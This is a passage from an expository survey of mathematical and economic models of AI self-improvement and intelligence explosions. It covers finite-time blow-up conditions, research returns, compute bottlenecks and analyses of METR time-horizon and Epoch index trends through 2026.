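- T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … has a finite total
- ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … grows without limit

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The proof is short. If the first sum is infinite, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite then. If the second sum is finite, even infinitely many loops cannot raise A above a certain level. If both conditions hold, infinitely many loops finish by a definite date and raise A above every level.

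Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. In the first of Ord's two examples, the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2 after a year, 8 after 18 months and 2,048 after 22 months. After 25 months it has 620 digits. But the total time the loops take, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … years, grows without limit, so only finitely many loops fit into any finite period. About 12,000 fit into ten years and 270 million into twenty, and A never becomes infinite.

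In the second example, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds just 1/n to A. The total gain is 69 after 50 years, 225 after 90 and 516 after 100. All the loops together take 100.6 years, so A becomes infinite within the next seven months.

The first example passes every level of practical importance within about two years, while the second barely grows for a century. So whether a curve has a critical time is a poor guide to how fast or how dangerous the growth would be.

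The theorem also shows that Solomonoff's loop can blow up in finite time even if computer speed doesn't grow exponentially from one generation to the next. Suppose the first generation of computers takes two years to design the next. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, all the generations together take 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total is infinite. Ord credits Moravec with finding this threshold.

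The conditions don't require much agreement about how to measure intelligence either. The improvement of chess programs looks linear on the usual rating scale, Elo, but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so a blow-up on one scale is also a blow-up on the other, even though growth may be exponential on only one of them.

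### How long real loops take

Ord's rough durations for some of the loops in AI development range from seconds for redesigning a scaffold (the prompts and tools around a model) to decades for replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the smallest circuits. Recent cases give a rough idea of how long chip designs and factories take. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips came out about two years apart, and the chipmaker TSMC's first advanced factory in Arizona took over three years to go from the start of construction to full production.

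| Loop | Rough duration | Main obstacle to a blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | Seconds | Gains run out if the model stays the same |
| Training a new model | Months | Training and testing take time |
| Designing a new chip | Two years | Design, testing and manufacture |
| Building a chip factory | Three to four years | Construction and equipment |
| New way of printing circuits | Decades | Long physical experiments |

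The fastest loop and the slower ones are likely to fail different conditions. A model can rewrite its own prompts thousands of times a day, but the gains probably add up to a finite total unless the model itself improves. A new manufacturing technique can allow large improvements, but nobody can install it in a week. Ord thinks further AI progress could shorten any of these loops considerably, but that each would eventually reach a minimum duration. He wants frontier AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. This would be more useful than tracking doubling times alone, since it could show that a loop is approaching its minimum.

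### Four phases with a minimum loop time

If each loop keeps improving capability by the same percentage, a minimum loop time turns super-exponential growth into a faster exponential. If each loop adds a fixed amount instead, growth becomes linear. Ord therefore thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases, which he numbers from 0 to 3.

Suppose each loop raises capability by 50%. The first loop takes six months, and each later loop is 10% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Capability levels off at a million times its starting value.

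| Phase | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human researchers produce exponential growth | Capability doubles every 10 months |
| 1 | AI shortens the loops, and growth is super-exponential | Over 50 months, capability rises about a thousandfold |
| 2 | Loops reach their minimum, and growth is exponential but faster | Capability doubles about every 7 weeks |
| 3 | Growth slows and capability levels off | Absolute growth peaks around month 67 |

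Without the minimum, the loops would add up to 60 months, and capability would then become infinite. With it, as in the example, capability in month 60 is roughly 50,000 times its starting level and still growing at nearly its fastest percentage rate. The critical time of 60 months is only ten months after the acceleration ends, but it is a poor guide to what happens next, because growth continues for many months before levelling off.

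The protection a minimum loop time gives depends on how long it is. If the loops could shrink to one day, capability in this example would hit its ceiling before the loops stopped shortening, and phase 2 would never happen. Ord has no estimate of the real minimum. He also warns that AI could be dangerous even without this acceleration, since research running at a steady ten times the speed would produce a decade of progress every year.

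### Random steps and fixed delays

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later mathematical paper, also bears on Ord's argument, although it starts from a different study of automated AI research. It models improvements as arriving at random, at a rate that rises as a power of capability. In one example, each improvement doubles capability, and the average waits are 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. These waits add up to 19 months, so growth in steps does blow up in finite time if the waits shrink quickly enough. Because the waits are random, the 90% range for the blow-up date is about 10 to 32 months. If progress consists of many 1% improvements instead, the range is only 15.5 to 17.9 months.

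In this model, the uncertainty about the date doesn't shrink relative to the time remaining. With doubling-sized improvements, when the expected remaining time has fallen to one month, the 90% range still runs from about half a month to 1.7 months. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody knows how large a typical improvement in AI is.

Li and colleagues also study a fixed delay D between an improvement in AI and its use in research:

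dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β)·[kA(t − D)]^λ

Here c and k are constants, λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Substituting B = A^β gives

dB/dt = C·B(t − D)^(λ/β)

with C another constant. During the first interval of length D, the right-hand side depends only on past values, which are finite, so B is finite at the end of the interval. The same argument works for the next interval and every one after it, so B never blows up.

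Even a short delay can greatly slow the growth of capability. With λ/β = 1.386 and the starting growth rate that Li and colleagues use, capability becomes infinite after 16.65 months if there is no delay. With a three-month delay, it reaches only about ten times its starting level in that time. In the long run, the logarithm of capability with this delay doubles every 6.4 months, which is double-exponential growth.

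This proof supports Ord's claim about fixed loops using an equation from growth economics, but it assumes that every improvement speeds up research only after a delay, so it doesn't apply if some improvements help immediately. It also keeps the delay fixed, so it can't show whether faster AI could shorten deployment enough to bring back the blow-up.

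## AI systems doing AI research

When Solomonoff and Moravec wrote their equations, people did almost all the research on computers. AI companies now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the next system. This feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note from an organisation that measures AI capabilities, finds that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, or to run without people. Whether the loop can blow up depends on its strength, and most current models of it start from an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas.

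### Jones's equation with artificial researchers

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. In the notation of Ord, it is

dA/dt = δL^λ·A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working at once make only twice as much progress. The exponent β, which is above zero, allows for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

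With a fixed number of researchers, L, technology, A, grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones obtained steady growth by letting L rise with the population. The percentage growth rate of technology is δL^λ·A^(−β), which stays constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is called the return to research. If it is 2, a research workforce growing by 3% a year keeps technology growing by 6% a year.

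AI changes the result because better technology can itself supply more researchers. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. If they do all the research, the amount of labour is compute times efficiency, L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ·A^(1+λ−β) = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β

If compute C is held constant, k is also constant, and r is the returns exponent from the simplest growth equations. Efficiency blows up if λ > β, that is, if the return to research is above 1.

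The table shows three cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| r | Tenth doubling takes | Thousandfold improvement after | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months | 46 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 60 months | never |
| 0.8 | 21 months | 121 months | never |

At r = 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the entire infinite series of doublings takes about 7.7 times as long as the first. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, but software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in about ten years.

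Ord calls this a model of a "labour explosion", because efficiency gives a company more artificial researchers without making any of them more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the same systems could also work on becoming smarter. That is fair, but the equation also favours rapid growth by leaving out the generation time and assuming that researchers need nothing except other researchers.

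*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback loop of AI improving AI in terms of how much an improvement speeds up later research, how quickly further progress becomes harder, and how long the improvement takes to add research capacity. People can remain in this loop without weakening it much if they evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently.

### Estimates of the return to research

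*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) is the usual evidence that they are. It compares research effort with results in industries from farming to semiconductors. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Density doubled roughly every two years, so it rose about two-million-fold over the same period. The model compares growth in logarithms, and by that measure density grew about five times as much as the number of researchers. The return to research on chips was therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1 for a blow-up. Chip research did get harder, but a workforce that grew as fast as chip density would have more than made up for it.

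Estimates for AI software are closer to the threshold and much less certain. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning. They put considerable probability on values above 1, but their range also extends below 1. The underlying measures of research effort and results are very imperfect.

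Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate a value of about 1. They assume that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by two-thirds a year, tripling efficiency, and that research effort has also roughly tripled each year. They also review earlier work, including a 2024 survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, and report that software progress would not accelerate without the extra feedback from AI labour.

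Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic about the loop. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue from past returns that AI researchers could overcome diminishing returns even with no additional chips. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated the size of the effect in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They give about a 60% chance that, once AI has fully automated AI research, better software alone will compress more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten. The two papers are not independent evidence because, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

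Better data on past steady growth would still not settle the date of a blow-up, because such data can be used to estimate only the ratio λ/β, while the speed of a blow-up depends on the difference λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the return to research is 1.2 and r is 1.1. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the return is still 1.2, so the same record of steady growth fits both cases, but r is only 1.05. If software efficiency initially triples every year, the blow-up comes after about 9 years in the first case and 18 in the second.

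### Tasks that resist automation

In the model so far, AI does every part of the research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines what happens when AI does only some of the tasks. It also distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

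A Type I explosion can occur if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate for other reasons. Each machine then produces ever more machines per year, much as in Nordhaus's simulation. A Type II explosion also requires the machines to improve the technology, with returns above the threshold.

Tasks that machines cannot do are a further obstacle. If a research project takes 100 days and AI reduces 90 of them to almost nothing, the project still takes about ten days. Making the AI a thousand times faster again would hardly shorten it, because the remaining ten days are human work. Aghion and his co-authors concluded that essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth more than the tasks machines do well.

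How serious this is depends on whether humans have to keep doing the tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI takes over half of the remaining work every year, the project shortens to five days, then two and a half, and the acceleration continues. Benjamin Jones (2025) later proposed measuring three things in any field of research: the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. A benchmark score measures at most AI's productivity.

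Partial automation may also produce a growth spurt that looks like the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that runs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each initially uses half the computation, progress on the improvable process might accelerate sharply for several years, but even reducing its computation to zero would only double the system's overall efficiency.

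Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's maximum speed, no amount of intelligence can make the code more than twice as fast. Tasks like this are easy to check automatically, so AI will probably speed them up first, which makes early results a poor guide to the strength of the whole feedback loop.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

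Several feedback loops can together produce a finite-time blow-up even when each is too weak to do so alone, as in Johansen and Sornette's equations for capital and technology. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to a network of research sectors. Better software helps design chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and a richer economy can pay for more of both. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

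Cunningham and colleagues express a version of this condition as a sum. They calculate the strengths of three feedback loops: one through better algorithms, one through the training compute and data that higher output pays for, and one through the extra compute used in research. Growth accelerates if the strengths add up to more than 1. With strengths of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, for example, no loop would be enough alone, but the total of 1.1 would be. The loop through output can also operate within one company, when it spends the revenue from a better model on more chips.

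*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson and colleagues about this model, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and 8% would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because diminishing returns have been much weaker for chips than elsewhere. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the modelled economy reaches a singularity within six years.

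The 13% figure depends on Davidson and colleagues' assumption that more of one kind of work always raises output, however scarce the other kinds are. This largely removes the problem of the remaining ten days. In their formula, a million times as much work on 13% of tasks multiplies output by about six, and more work would multiply it further. If every task were strictly necessary and the others took as long as before, finishing the same 13% instantly would raise output by only 15%. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks are important in the economics of AI, and show that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. How quickly AI does so is an assumption rather than a result of the model. They also note that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity.

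The chip loops may be stronger than the software loop, but they are slower because they involve factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, subjective odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic growth under transformative AI* finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth, while automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone.

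### Experiments that need compute

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that AI research depends on experiments. A million artificial researchers can propose a million new training methods, but testing them requires chips, and more thinking does not produce more chips. Most research compute already goes to such tests. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

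How strong the objection is depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute, which measures how well clever planning can replace extra experiments. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important in a standard formula, and AI multiplies the labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort rises | With unlimited labour |
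|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | never more than 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | no limit |
| 2 | 266-fold | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is below 1, the shortage of compute eventually stops the feedback and prevents a blow-up. If it is well above 1, the shortage causes a one-time loss, but a blow-up still requires only that the return to research exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, the return must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research effort. Researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models in one 2024 estimate. If that is a fair measure of labour's share, the return would have to exceed 3, which is far above Cunningham and colleagues' value.

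In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative cost of labour and compute at leading AI companies to try to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. Labour and compute substitute easily for each other in one version of their model but not in another, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

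Eth and Davidson have a good reply to the objection, which is that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Because both inputs rise together, it no longer matters how easily one can replace the other, and the threshold for the return to research falls back to 1.

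More efficient software lets a fixed stock of chips run more useful experiments only if experiments of the old quality are still informative. Suppose a laboratory can trust a new method only after testing it in a run that uses a tenth as much compute as its largest model. As long as the largest model uses the same compute as before, the same chips allow the same number of tests, however efficient the software has become. Whitfill and Wu's two results therefore reflect a real disagreement about how AI research works.

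Evidence on algorithmic progress gives some support to the objection. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, as Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, found that efficiency in the main stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some advances seem to help only with a lot of compute. In an extreme case, every further advance would need more compute than companies had, and automated research would produce methods they could not use. However, researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more of it.

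Time is another constraint, since training a model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson find possible workarounds for both training time and expensive experiments. They argue that a runaway loop is possible, but don't show that the workarounds would be enough to keep it accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies settle the question by randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute. Since this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would come from people who regularly choose between more researchers and more compute.

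### How strong the loop is in 2026

AI companies have published several figures on their own use of AI, and nearly all are rising. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in merged lines of code per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from using that model.

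OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share that grows 100-fold must start below 1%, so the large multiple partly reflects a small base. Spending per person shows the scale more clearly. According to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026) on his weblog, the median OpenAI researcher used almost no paid AI in February and about $600 worth a day by late August. At that rate, a year's use would cost between $150,000 and $220,000, depending on whether weekends count, which makes AI a substantial research input.

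None of these figures directly measures faster progress. Spending is an input to research, and an engineer can merge eight times as many lines of code without making eight times as many discoveries. Self-reported gains are also unreliable. A randomised trial with experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed them down, and METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

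Cunningham and colleagues try to use such figures to test for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the number of people and the amount of compute stopped growing. This requires the returns exponent r, measured at the present level of technology, to exceed 1. The condition is weaker than the one for a blow-up, since growth proportional to A·log A meets it without blowing up.

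Their test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI for engineers was not clearly above zero. Even if the fourfold gain were real, it would be only 9% per point over those 16 points. Research productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

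Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. The claim that it is not yet strong enough is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because the threshold depends on how fast software has been improving. They list several published estimates of that speed but use only one. The table repeats the calculation with the others, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

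| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (main training stage, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (main training stage, large models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the estimate they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all software improvements) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all software improvements) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. It is doubtful that the condition has been met, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and labour is only one part of research effort. If the true figure is closer to twofold, as the upper end of METR's survey suggests, the gain is only about 4% per point, below every threshold in the table. Still, the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends more on distrusting the survey of Anthropic's staff than on the model.

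Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 17 to 19% per point, above the threshold Cunningham and colleagues calculate. They expect the effect of each point to have grown, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than that from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them write in METR's note that the calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

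In 2020, Kendiukhov described how a shift from exponential to hyperbolic growth could show up in the data. In his basic model, human engineers improve AI at a constant percentage rate until it matches them, and then AI takes over the work and growth becomes hyperbolic. Progress is exactly exponential until the takeover, so earlier data would give no warning. He added that AI may begin to speed up its own development before it matches the engineers, in which case progress should rise above the exponential trend while people are still doing much of the work.

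Even if AI speeds up AI research, the faster progress might be confined to a few abilities. The feedback loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, which is easier to check than most work. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in such narrow abilities more likely in the near term than one that also covers the broad range of skills used in the economy. Scores in programming and mathematics could then rise ever faster while AI's effect on economic output grew no faster than before.

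## Measured AI capabilities: exponential, hyperbola or S-curve

Equations for automated AI research allow either a blow-up or a levelling-off, so it would help to know which curve AI capability has followed so far. Most test results can't show this, because a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a maximum score of 100%. Scores on any benchmark that AI eventually masters have to flatten, even if ability keeps growing. METR therefore proposed a measure with no upper limit, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

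### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length, t. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a logistic curve summarised its results:

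p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. A model working alone usually finishes them several times faster. The two hours is also the time for someone new to the work. On a few real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

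The same formula shows why percentage scores mislead. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%, so β is roughly 0.86. The table gives the resulting success rate on one-hour tasks.

| Time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 23% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 16 hours | 92% |
| 64 hours | 97% |

Each row multiplies the horizon by four. If the horizon grows exponentially, the rows are evenly spaced in time, and the score follows an exact logistic curve. Someone who saw only the scores would think progress began to slow once models passed 50%.

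### A doubling every seven months

The horizon rose from about 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for its o3 model in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. An exponential curve accounted for at least 96% of the variation. If this trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029.

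Straight lines and hyperbolas fitted poorly. On a hyperbola with d = 1, the time left before t_c is inversely proportional to the horizon. The horizon had grown 3,300-fold in the six years before o3's release, so this curve would have put the blow-up within a day of that release. A hyperbola with a much smaller d is harder to exclude because it looks almost exponential.

Kwa and colleagues also considered a logistic curve, but set it aside because the horizon showed no sign of levelling off. They argued that predicting when growth will stop is essentially impossible with only the early part of such a curve. They had just 12 frontier models and preferred a two-parameter curve to one with more parameters.

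### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to data from 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already started to slow.

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation, in which base models, trained mainly to predict text, improved quickly and then approached a limit just as companies began training models to reason step by step, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. They give each technology its own sigmoid (another name for the logistic curve) and multiply the two. The base sigmoid has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning sigmoid on 6 June 2026. They prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. Sustained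 exponential growth would then need regular breakthroughs as large as reasoning.

The table shows the errors they report. They don't state the units, but only minutes make sense. In squared hours, an error of 340 would mean missing by 18 hours, when no model in their data had reached even three hours.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
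| Two sigmoids | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 |
| Two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The last row shows why the errors in this table should be compared with caution. A product of two exponentials includes METR's single exponential as a special case, so its best fit should be at least as good, yet its error is eight times as large. This can happen because only the single sigmoid was chosen to minimise the error in the table. METR's exponential minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-part curves maximise the probability of the task results. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

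### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Which curve fits best depends largely on whether the time horizons are fitted in minutes or as logarithms. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes. A logistic curve in minutes that follows the models of 2024 and 2025 and has its inflection point on 6 June 2025 therefore levels off at about three and a half hours.

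This curve falls much too fast going back in time. It gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of roughly 15 seconds instead of the measured five minutes, and GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second instead of two seconds. The error on GPT-2 adds only about 0.001 to the sum of squared errors in minutes, whereas a 12-minute error on a 2025 model adds 144, so the latest models almost entirely determine the fit. In a fit to the logarithms of the horizons, a 12-minute error on a long horizon hardly matters, but missing GPT-2 by a factor of tens of thousands ruins the fit.

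Logarithms seem the better choice because the measurement errors are proportional to the values measured. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the data of Ge and colleagues, was 173 minutes with a range of 81 to 411, so matching it to within five minutes is weak evidence for a curve. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, and it would have fewer than ten relevant data points if models from as early as 2019 were set aside as unnecessary for a 2026 forecast.

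### Measurements above the ceiling

Later models had measured horizons above the single sigmoid's ceiling of about three and a half hours. On the same set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, though its range, from under two hours to 21 hours, still included the ceiling. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives 11 hours 59 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, to its regularly updated chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

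These later values come from a revised set of 228 tasks, which raised some estimates. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion would put it at about five and a half hours.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. It drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. Better results on short tasks can lower the estimate. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve could then drop more steeply. Errors in the human completion times probably inflate the longest horizons. METR estimates a correction of about 30%, but can't rule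 out anything from zero to 60%.

If we count only private tasks and apply a 30% correction, Opus 4.6 would be at about five hours, close to the adjusted ceiling. That model alone doesn't refute the sigmoid, but Mythos Preview makes the sigmoid very hard to defend.

The two-sigmoid version has done little better. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when the original seven-month doubling trend reaches only about four hours. The reasoning part would then be halfway to its ceiling, so the plateau should be below ten hours unless base models still had far to rise. The reported 16 hours exceeds that, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

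Higher ceilings remain possible. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, compared four curves using data up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025: one exponential, two faster than exponential and one that levelled off. All four predicted the task results about equally well, but the saturating curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the others eventually did. Kwa objected in the discussion that the alternatives would fit the older models badly. The author then added those models and found little difference in fit, though a single smooth curve fitted a visible kink in the data poorly.

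A plateau could also appear because METR runs out of difficult tasks. The revised set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the set as nearly saturated. If the next few models all score around 20 hours, a shortage of hard tasks will be a more likely cause than a limit on AI.

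### Shrinking doubling times

The same record can suggest the opposite conclusion. The doubling time gets shorter when the calculation starts later, as it would on a hyperbola.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the acceleration comes from the revision itself, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for recent models. METR thinks the new tasks follow a slightly different underlying trend, but the doubling time shortens on either set of tasks.

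These periods overlap, so they can't show whether the change was gradual. Non-overlapping periods are more informative. The next table uses revised estimates wherever they exist.

| Period | Change in horizon | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – March 2023 | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 222 days |
| March 2023 – May 2024 | 3.5 to 5 minutes | over 500 days |
| May 2024 – February 2025 | 5 to 60 minutes | 80 days |
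| February – August 2025 | 60 to 214 minutes | 89 days |
| August 2025 – February 2026 | 214 to 719 minutes | 104 days |

Growth nearly stopped for a year, then became more than twice as fast as before 2023, and has not clearly accelerated since. A hyperbola fits this pattern badly. One that matches the average growth rates before March 2023 and after May 2024 has a d of about 0.18 and blows up around early 2027. But it implies a doubling time of about 63 days in the last period, when the measured one was 104 days.

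The rise from 80 to 104 days isn't good evidence of a slowdown either. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. Only the last value in the table includes the correction, which makes the final period look slower than it was. Each estimate is also uncertain by roughly a factor of two in both directions, which is enough to substantially change the number of doublings in a six-month period. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that tasks that take people equally long often differ fivefold in effective length for AI. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks cover the range from one to four hours, where most of 2025's progress took place.

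The flat year may also be partly noise. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was plainly more capable than GPT-4, although METR's ranges for the two overlap substantially. If the horizons for 2023 and early 2024 are somewhat wrong, the change of pace was less sudden than the table suggests. But noise of this size can't easily explain a difference between 222 and about 90 days per doubling, sustained over seven doublings.

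One change of slope in 2024 therefore fits the data better than a hyperbola. The change coincides with the first reasoning models, and Kwa and colleagues had already suggested that training models to carry out long sequences of actions might explain faster growth. They added that this could be a one-time boost from easy gains, in which case growth would slow again.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

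The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and also has no maximum score, shows the same break. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research institute Epoch AI finds that the best score grew by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The top score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is about 16 points a year, so growth has stayed nearly linear since the break.

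The index covers six months that METR's tasks could not measure well, and shows neither a plateau nor a clear further acceleration. It is not fully independent of METR's measure, since both consist largely of problems that computers can mark automatically.

A straight line on this index is compatible with an exponential rise in time horizons. The index rises 15 points a year while the time horizon doubles about four times, so each doubling corresponds to roughly four points. The index thus behaves much like the logarithm of the time horizon. As with chess ratings, the choice of measure determines whether progress looks linear or exponential.

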